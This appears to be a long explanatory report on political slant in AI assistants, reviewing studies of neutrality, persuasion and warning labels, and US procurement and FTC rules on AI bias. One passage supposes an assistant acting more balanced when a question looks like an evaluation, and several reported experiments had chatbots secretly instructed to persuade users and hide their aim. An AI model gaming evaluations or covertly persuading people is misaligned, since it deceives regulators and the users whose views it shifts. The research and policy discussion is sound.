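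Grok's default answers had almost no gap on average but were on the frontier for only 5% of issues, because both sides usually preferred something else. The average gap was small partly because opposite slants cancelled out. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and transgender athletes. Grok would have ranked as the most neutral of the five on the overall average alone.

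Balanced answers lost the most approval on some of the most bitter issues. Abortion opponents' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers on their side, and the liberal side's approval was 14% lower on moving police money to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side's case. One participant wrote that there were not two sides to school vouchers, although vouchers were one of the issues on which the two sides agreed most about what made a good answer.

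The study divided people by their position on each issue. This matters for the death penalty because opinions on it were only weakly related to the usual liberal-conservative divide. A standard that balanced Republican and Democratic approval could therefore allow an answer that supporters of the death penalty like much more than opponents do.

The study provides better evidence about kinds of answers than about particular answers. Participants gave 29,736 sets of ratings to 1,600 answers, which is fewer than 19 per answer, split between the two sides of an issue. Each kind of answer received about 186 sets of ratings on each issue, or 93 from each side if opinion was evenly divided. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average from 93 people has a standard error of about 0.03, so chance could sometimes determine which kind of answer scores higher on a single issue when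 the averages are close.

### What approval can't measure

A legal mandate would give people a reason to rate answers dishonestly. Suppose the death penalty's opponents all agreed to rate the explanation of both cases 0.30 instead of 0.64. Both sides would then rate it below the argument for keeping the penalty, which gets 0.80 from supporters and 0.40 from opponents, so the balanced answer would no longer be on the frontier. Of the two remaining answers, the argument for abolition has the smaller gap, 0.33 against 0.40, so it would count as neutral under the mandate. A regulator could make this harder by using a random sample of people who don't know what their ratings are for.

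Approval is also different from truth. Stray and colleagues tested only questions of policy, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. That pressure would not work for a fact that embarrasses both sides, since leaving it out could please everyone. A mandate based on approval would need a separate accuracy rule, like the one British broadcasters already have.

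Somebody also has to decide which positions an answer should include. Stray and colleagues suggest using each group's share of the population. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population should have its position included. Like other standards based on public opinion, this one would have included the views of slavery's defenders in 1850. The researchers would make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence, but otherwise they think excluding a large group is more dangerous than repeating its views.

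### Why tests of the same assistants disagree

Two tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), published in the *Washington Post* in June, reported that 80% of the answers from the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments and one answer gave only right-leaning arguments. In October, Sweden's Chalmers University of Technology published *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), which describes GPT's texts as mostly neutral and balanced. The table compares these with the other tests of OpenAI's models.

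| Test | Request | Judge | Result for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization Research Lab, 2025 | Questions on 30 American topics | 10,007 Americans | The most slanted of the companies tested |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 500 questions, from neutral to charged | GPT-5 thinking | Close to its standard except on charged questions |
| Stray and colleagues, 2026 | 200 questions from Reddit | 7,434 Americans | Approval of 0.72 from liberals and 0.60 from conservatives |
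| Schaul, 2026 | American policy questions, answered in 30 words | A reporter | 80% of answers only left-leaning |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026 | Writing tasks in Swedish | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly neutral on 77 of 107 issues |

The *Post* used questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study but limited the answers to 30 words. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. That is reasonable, but 30 words are enough for a balanced answer on the death penalty: "Supporters say execution delivers justice and may deter murder; opponents cite wrongful convictions and unequal sentencing. Evidence on deterrence is inconclusive, so the choice depends largely on your values." Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The word limit probably showed which side a model puts first, which is also what users see when they read only the first line of an answer.

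OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The *Post* had asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable. But it used the developer interface with its own system prompt, so the models may have behaved differently in the companies' apps. The difference in format may also explain why Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question in Brookings' quizzes but made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones in the *Post*'s test.

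In the Swedish study *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 proposals, mostly from online guides that match voters with parties. Each task had neutral, positive and negative versions, which produced about 148,000 texts. But some "neutral" versions were hardly neutral. One asked for an argumentative essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, and an assistant that argues for the euro in reply is only doing what the user asked.

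The results suggest that the models often agreed with whatever proposal they were given. Given the neutral versions, no model opposed any of the 107 proposals in most of its texts. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 for repealing the law on changing legal gender, although these proposals come from opposite sides. A model that agrees with both left-wing and right-wing proposals will look centrist on average.

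*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found the same problem by comparing prompts made from templates with prompts an AI wrote in the style of real users. For the same model and topic, the templates exaggerated the model's lean in the direction of the inserted phrase, most visibly when the user was supposed to be neutral. People also thought the templated prompts were less likely to have come from a real user.

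The comparison with Swedish parties has another flaw. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, but the study coded each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0. A model that is neutral on every issue scores 0 throughout, so it will be closest to whichever party gives the mildest answers. If one party scores 1 and −1 on two issues and another scores 2 and −2, the model's average distance is 1 from the first and 2 from the second, though it agrees with neither. GPT was neutral so often that its distances may mostly reflect how mild each party's answers were. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

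The finding about Grok is stronger because all six models got the same prompts. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok's answers averaged 1.22 and the other five models' averaged −0.03. Grok's answers were also more favourable than the others' to jailing children, banning burqas in public and deporting people with dual citizenship. A tendency to agree with whatever is proposed can't easily explain why Grok's answers were so much more favourable to these measures, or why they opposed a third legal gender when the other models' answers supported one.

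These results also depend on the grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified all the Swedish texts, including those by another Gemini model, and the researchers had not finished checking a sample of 540 by hand. The *Post*'s reporter sorted answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. This method is easy to check, but it groups an answer that gives the other side one grudging clause with a careful summary of both sides.

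Whether an assistant counts as impartial also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar test in the United States, all the models leaned towards the Democrats. An assistant that endorsed tax-funded health care for everyone would be taking a side there, but stating the cross-party consensus in Sweden. The language of a test can also change the result, even if the questions are the same. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a popular political quiz to eight smaller models in 14 languages and 300 different set-ups. Most leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the language, the instructions and the answer format all significantly influenced the scores.

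Changes between versions of a model are the hardest to isolate. Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning major model in late summer 2025. In Stray and colleagues' study, Grok 4.1 was about even on average. In the *Post*'s test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model did, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. In Sweden, Grok 4.3 was clearly to the right of the other models on migration, crime and gender. xAI may well have moved Grok to the right over that year, but each test also used different questions and judges.

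The studies with American questions and human judges broadly agree that most default answers lean left, but they differ on how much. The *Post*'s 80% is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. In Stray and colleagues' study, where people read fuller answers to real users' questions, conservatives approved of GPT's answers only moderately less than liberals did. The Swedish results don't contradict this, since they come from another country and don't measure left and right in the American sense.

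A mandate would need a fixed procedure, but a fixed test is easier to game. Some Volkswagen diesel cars cut their emissions only when their software detected a test, and an assistant could be more balanced when a question looks like part of an evaluation. Chalkidis found that AI models were much better than people at telling template prompts from realistic ones, though the study did not examine whether the models answer the two kinds differently. A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping its questions secret and writing new ones for each round.

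Outside tests also lag behind new releases. Stray and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, and the Swedish team collected texts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the summer of 2026. By September, Anthropic had released Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, and the even-handedness scores it published for them came from its own grader.

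## What happens when users are told of an assistant's slant

An undeclared slant would do little harm if people noticed and discounted it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested whether people do. In their study, 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, discussed political questions with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while the rest got a neutral version.

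In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the assistant and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative version took an average of 5.7 percentage points away from education and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version took 6.6 points from public safety and gave education 5.0 more. The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things. The conservative version, for example, talked more about keeping citizens safe.

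The other task covered obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a kind of marriage that is harder to end. People usually moved towards the assistant's side on these topics too. But the liberal version didn't raise support for liberal causes more than the neutral version did, apparently because the neutral version also moved people to the left.

About 54% of the people who used a slanted version noticed the bias, and it influenced them about as much as everyone else. This is only weak evidence that awareness doesn't protect people, since only about 100 people noticed, and some of them may have noticed because their conversations were more heavily slanted.

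Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied a slant that is harder to see. They gave 1,912 Americans short, accurate summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some summaries came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the others, some by default and some with instructions to take a liberal or conservative angle. The researchers then scored readers' opinions on strikes and on teaching about social justice from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

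Readers averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal summaries and 3.36 after the conservative ones. The liberal summaries moved readers of every political leaning, but the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. The gap between Wikipedia and the default summaries shows that GPT-4o wrote to the left of Wikipedia, but not which of the two was closer to neutral.

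These effects are small and probably depend on the choice of events. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. He said the September 11 attacks would probably have produced none because people already have firm views about them. Fisher and colleagues also chose unfamiliar topics for their opinion task, such as covenant marriage, on which far fewer Americans have an opinion to defend than on the death penalty.

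### Warning people that the assistant is against them

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether warning users about an assistant's slant helps by choosing at random which participants received a warning. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

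A quarter of the participants saw no message before the conversation. Another quarter read an even-handed caution that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them and that people should treat them as "helpful tools". The other half read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. Republicans were told that its training data contained a lot of left-leaning material, and Democrats were told the same about right-leaning material. Half of the people given this warning also read that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given money to the other side, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.

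Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The even-handed caution made almost no difference. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% of those without a warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the longer partisan warning.

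People who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued back more than the others. Afterwards, they trusted AI chatbots slightly less and were less willing to let one challenge their opinions again.

Democrats and Republicans received opposite accusations about the same model, and both groups became harder to persuade. The researchers used only real photographs and accurate facts about Altman, who has given money to politicians on both sides. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned only that the training data "could lead to subtle biases". A politician could therefore weaken an assistant's influence by carefully selecting true facts, even if its answers were not slanted.

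### Telling people what the assistant is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report a British experiment that tested a notice about the assistant's purpose rather than its politics. In late July 2026, they had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They told everyone that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

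One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both saying that the content was AI-generated. European law now requires roughly this kind of notice. The third group saw the same notices, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group with no notice and by 13.1 points in the group that learned only that it was talking to an AI. It rose by 6.3 points in the group that read the instructions. The AI label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew that they had been talking to a chatbot.

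The quoted instructions also made people see the conversation as more manipulative, argue back more and favour stronger penalties for the campaign, but did not make them noticeably angrier. Since the notice revealed the chatbot's position, method and concealment together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. My guess is the concealment, but nobody has tested the parts separately. A campaign that openly declares its position might lose less influence.

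Two American experiments provide a little evidence on that last guess. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 people talk to models instructed to change their minds. Some first read a general warning that AI can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasize one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue in their conversation.

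| What people learned before the conversation | Experiment | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Almost none |
| The model's training data favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% less |
| The same, plus its maker's links to the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% less |
| The content is AI-generated | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Almost none |
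| The same, plus the chatbot's instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% less |
| AI can be told to persuade or manipulate people | Orchinik and Rand | About 46% less |
| The same, plus the side this model will argue for | Orchinik and Rand | No clear difference from the general warning |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different models, topics and people. But the notices that worked all gave people a reason to think that the assistant might be working against them. Neither the even-handed caution nor the general warning names a side. The general warning, which describes manipulation, reduced persuasion, while the even-handed caution, which describes errors that developers are trying to fix, did not.

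Telling users which side the assistant favored added surprisingly little to the warning's effect. In the discounting model of the hotel tax, readers who know which way a source leans can correct for it and make better use of what remains. If people did this, a warning that named the side should have worked differently from one that didn't. Orchinik and Rand's participants seem to have resisted the whole argument instead. But the second experiment had only 1,216 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the two warnings.

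### What a declared viewpoint adds

None of these notices is quite a declared viewpoint. A newspaper that calls itself conservative chooses its own label. An accusation of bias usually comes from an opponent, who has a reason to exaggerate, and a label saying that AI wrote a text doesn't indicate the text's politics. The British notice did reveal a position, but one that the chatbot had been instructed to hide.

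He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, came closer to testing the newspaper arrangement. They built two fact-checking chatbots, one that searched left-leaning news sites and one that searched right-leaning ones, and told each to answer from the matching perspective. They showed participants examples of each chatbot's sources, such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and used coloured badges to mark the leaning of each cited source. They did not describe either chatbot as liberal or conservative, but most people worked out which way each one leaned.

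In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, checked four with each chatbot and then rated them again. Trust rose by an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly called a headline true and fell by an average of 0.78 when it correctly called one false. Whether the chatbot's politics matched the participant's made very little difference.

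The exception was that people were less convinced when a chatbot from the other side confirmed a headline that favored that side. A Republican has some reason to wonder whether a liberal chatbot would confirm a story flattering to Democrats even if it were false.

This suggests that an assistant can show its politics and still persuade people on the other side, at least about facts. But He and colleagues did not test a version that hid its sources, so they can't tell how much the signals reduced the chatbots' influence. Both chatbots also had to consult independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, which a partisan assistant on the market might not do.

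### Protection against errors and against corrections

A warning can protect people from a misleading argument, but it can also keep them from being corrected. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT argued for the view that most economists hold, so the people who resisted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. Participants in the other two studies responded in much the same way, but there a model argued for one side of a disputed policy, so resisting it looks more like good judgement.

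The value of a warning that weakens an assistant's influence depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose an assistant contradicts its users in 100 conversations and moves them 10 points each time. If it is right in 80 of them, it moves people 800 points towards the truth and 200 points away from it, for a net gain of 600. A warning that halves its influence cuts that gain to 300. If the assistant is right in only 40 conversations, it moves people a net 200 points away from the truth, and the warning reduces that to 100.

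If a warning weakens every argument equally, it helps only when the assistant misleads people more often than it corrects them. The chatbots tested by He and colleagues correctly judged between 80% and 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. A general warning about chatbots like these would probably do more harm than good. A warning would make more sense for a chatbot built to win arguments. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with facts and evidence, but those arguments tended to be less accurate.

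Ideally, people would resist only a chatbot's errors, but they had trouble recognizing them. When a chatbot in He and colleagues' experiments called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point, roughly as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, raising trust by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other.

Warnings can also reduce trust in AI generally, which would affect answers unrelated to politics. The effect may depend on the wording. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings lowered trust in chatbots slightly. Orchinik and Rand's warning about manipulation had no clear effect on trust in AI, although their results don't rule out a drop of about two points out of 100.

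### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All the warning experiments ensured that a persuasive conversation took place, but in everyday life people mostly ask assistants about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore built their own assistant and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some users' existing views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

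The other participants used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks. At the end, some of them had one conversation about basic income with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
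| Typical number of words naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of secret persuasion. The one-point shift in support for the payment was too small to distinguish from zero, but the shift in overall attitudes was barely statistically significant.

The assistant seldom had an opportunity to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly instructed assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the platform for everyone, but 40% of that group still never saw a mention. Basic income was a fairly easy subject to bring up, since it bears on jobs and money, whereas questions about abortion made up only 0.04% of conversations.

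But rarity explains only part of the difference. For people who saw at least one argument because of the secret instructions, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the overt effect. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much weaker than a full argument. Some people may also have forgotten the remark by the final survey, whereas the overt group answered right after its conversation.

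Short experiments can therefore measure how well an assistant persuades someone who is paying attention, but not how much persuasion happens in ordinary use. They could overstate the benefits of warnings for the same reason. Halving an effect of 0.36 standard deviations prevents a shift of 0.18, but halving an effect of 0.034 prevents a shift of only 0.017. A warning that is always on display may also weaken the effect of accurate answers on every subject.

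The field experiment doesn't show that a general political slant is harmless. It tested an assistant that slipped one opinion into conversations about other topics, whereas an assistant with a left-wing or right-wing slant could show it whenever someone asked about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026 in which 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, but about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Over years, with millions of users, even a very small shift could decide a close election.

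Fisher and colleagues could not settle whether noticing a slant protects people from it, but this study also offers a partial answer. Participants who had the overt conversation rated their chatbot as far more biased than those who chatted about autumn rated theirs, yet it still persuaded them. The stealth group rated their assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose some customers.

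### Assistants sold with a viewpoint

A few companies already advertise their assistants' politics, but this doesn't reliably tell users what an assistant will say about a particular issue. Gab is the clearest about the politics of its assistant, Arya, which is conservative. When Brookings asked Arya to rate the two main American parties out of 100, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other assistant gave both 50 or declined. But when Brookings asked Arya each of its 80 or so quiz questions three times, the answers differed 42.5% of the time.

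Grok is harder to classify. Elon Musk has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI, but xAI calls it truth-seeking, which is a claim to be right rather than a declaration of conservative views. Brookings found that Grok had moved to the right on one political quiz, but the other quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal". PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports that Grok and four other models reached the same conclusion on nine of ten polarizing statements in a test. Some of those statements were about facts, such as whether climate change is a hoax, so agreement on them is weak evidence of Grok's values.

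xAI's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, presents itself as less biased than Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia version reads as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats, that is true only about half the time. On both sites, the author seems more conservative when the politician is more conservative, but the increase is about twice as steep on Grokipedia.

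If that pattern is right, how far Grokipedia leans right depends on the subject. A "conservative" label would fit its articles on Republicans but mislead readers of its articles on many Democrats. "Less biased" would be accurate only if Wikipedia had treated Republicans unfairly, which the comparison can't establish.

### Who chooses which assistant

People choose assistants partly by politics when they can see a difference. In their second experiment, He and colleagues let 293 Americans pick one of the two fact-checking chatbots after seeing the lists of sources. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) picked the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives still chose the left-leaning chatbot, perhaps because they recognized or trusted more of its sources.

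On X, users can ask Grok or Perplexity, another AI service, to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected almost 1.7 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. This is a correlation, and Grok belongs to the company that runs X, so politics may not be the only reason for their choice.

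The choice of service can affect what people are told. When both services checked the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. In those cases, someone who asked only one service would get a confident verdict and no sign that the other had reached the opposite one.

An assistant's name can work as a political label even if the company never declares a viewpoint. Renault and colleagues showed fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but naming Perplexity did not divide them in this way.

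This sorting is a problem for warnings because most of the experiments tested an assistant that argued against the user. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the model opposed their party, and Orchinik and Rand's models nearly always disputed what the participant had said. A conservative who picks a conservative assistant will mostly hear agreement and may see no reason to resist it.

The closest evidence comes from a study of flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an assistant that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Some saw a warning banner about this throughout the conversation. They trusted the assistant a little less and considered it less objective, but it influenced them almost as much as it influenced people who saw no warning.

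That study was about flattery, not political slant, and the British experiment points somewhat the other way. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that participants who already supported the policy the chatbot was promoting reacted differently to the quoted instructions than opponents did. Nobody seems to have run the most useful test, which would let people choose a partisan assistant, tell some of them plainly about its slant and then measure whether those people believed fewer of its errors.

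## Government rules on neutrality and disclosure for AI

The US government requires the AI models it buys to be politically neutral, but a vendor can meet part of that requirement by disclosing a model's slant. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has also proposed treating undisclosed slant as deception when companies sell AI to the public.

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), in July 2025. It limits federal agencies to language models that developers built according to two principles.

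The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order defines DEI to include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, and gives no example of a right-wing dogma. Some of these ideas involve factual questions, such as how well tests of unconscious bias predict behaviour, on which psychologists disagree. A model that summarized their evidence could satisfy the first principle and still draw a complaint under the second.

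Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may therefore write a one-sided essay if a user asks for one. The order doesn't define "readily accessible", but it instructs the White House budget office to let vendors comply with the neutrality principle by being transparent about ideological judgments. They can do this by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results.

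As written, the order could therefore allow an openly conservative assistant to qualify for a federal contract. British broadcasting rules also allow programmes with a declared viewpoint, but they require the channel to air opposing views, which the order does not.

### What vendors must hand over

In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget director Russell Vought (2025) explained to agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

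Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document, often called a model card or system card, which usually covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more information if its planned use calls for it, including system prompts, results of political bias tests, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and any training that took place outside the United States. It can also ask about changes a developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, which would include state governments such as Colorado's and foreign governments such as China's.

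This arrangement provides less disclosure than the order's exception suggests. System prompts are only on the optional list, and vendors send these documents to the agency buying the model. A federal employee who asks the assistant about sentencing policy may never see them, and employees can't correct for a slant that only the purchasing office knows about.

The memorandum recommends making these requirements *material* to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. If the agency terminates after allowing a reasonable period to correct the problem, the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. A contractor that lies about meeting a material requirement may also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

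The customer decides whether the vendor has complied. No independent regulator hears complaints, and the order gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. Agencies that use free open-source models need only check them against the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it, but the order has no expiry date.

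### From the order to the contracts

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memorandum into contract terms. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, default answers may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for bias, partly with pairs of matching prompts, and repeat the tests at least once a year unless the government sets another schedule. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense. The department can withhold payment from a contractor that fails to do so in time.

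These terms are stricter than the order in two ways. The order forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments, while the department also holds contractors responsible for unintended slant. The contract clause also omits the order's exception for "readily accessible" judgments, although the department's letter to its staff repeats it. An openly conservative assistant might satisfy the order but would break this clause.

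Read literally, the ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint would also stop an assistant from stating as fact that humans are warming the climate. The clause's separate duty of accuracy should prevent that result, but the clause has no equivalent of the British word "due" to explain how the two duties fit together.

The clause applies to contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. It excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

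The General Services Administration (GSA) buys technology for much of the government, so its contract terms affect many vendors. It published a draft contract clause on AI in March 2026 and a revised one in June. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the revision removed a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and would ban contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other methods. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that GSA also dropped a qualifier about "commercial efforts", which made the neutrality duty stricter.

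Vendors won some concessions in the June draft, including limits on liability and an exemption for models built into common commercial products (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). But Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

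GSA issued the clause around the start of October. It used a *deviation*, which lets an agency use new terms before it completes formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause includes some changes industry groups had requested and takes effect on 19 October. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

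### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The executive order said that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market. A second executive order, from December 2025, told the FTC to explain how federal law applies when states require AI companies to alter "truthful outputs". In July 2026, a year after the first order, the FTC proposed a policy for the private market in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

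Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the commission applies this ban to ideological slant in AI systems. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. Consumers therefore reasonably expect answers free of hidden ideological aims. A company that deliberately steers its system towards an ideological aim without disclosing it may be deceiving them.

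Ordinary factual mistakes caused by the limits of the technology would not count, although lying about how often they happen could. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

The FTC's proposal and the purchasing rules treat the same slant differently. Suppose an assistant's answers favour keeping the death penalty.

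| How the slant arose | Executive order | Energy Department clause | GSA draft of June 2026 | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| The developer intended it and told users | Allowed | Breach | Probably a breach | Allowed if the disclosure is prominent |
| The developer intended it and hid it | Breach | Breach | Breach | Possibly deceptive |
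| The developer did not intend it | Probably allowed | Breach if systematic | Probably allowed | Not covered |

The entries for the GSA draft rely on the passages quoted by Venable and by Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) of TechFreedom, a think tank. Those passages contain no exception for disclosed judgments.

The FTC approved the request for comments by a vote of two to none and accepted comments until 31 July. It had not adopted a final version of the proposal by the end of August, and there is no sign that it had done so by early December.

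### What the critics say

The critics' simplest objection is that the FTC has little evidence about what consumers expect. Its proposal cites a finding that 8.7% of Claude's users check important facts, and the FTC infers that people trust the answers they don't check. Szóka and colleagues reply that people who don't check may be busy or lazy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on technology and free expression, add that companies make different promises about their assistants. The proposal quotes xAI marketing Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic marketing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", so consumers have some reason to expect the two assistants to differ.

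The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC would have to show that a company's misrepresentation was material and likely to mislead reasonable customers. The FTC's earlier AI cases concerned claims about what a product could do. In one, a company advertised a chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer, and the FTC could test that claim without deciding whether the chatbot's politics were fair.

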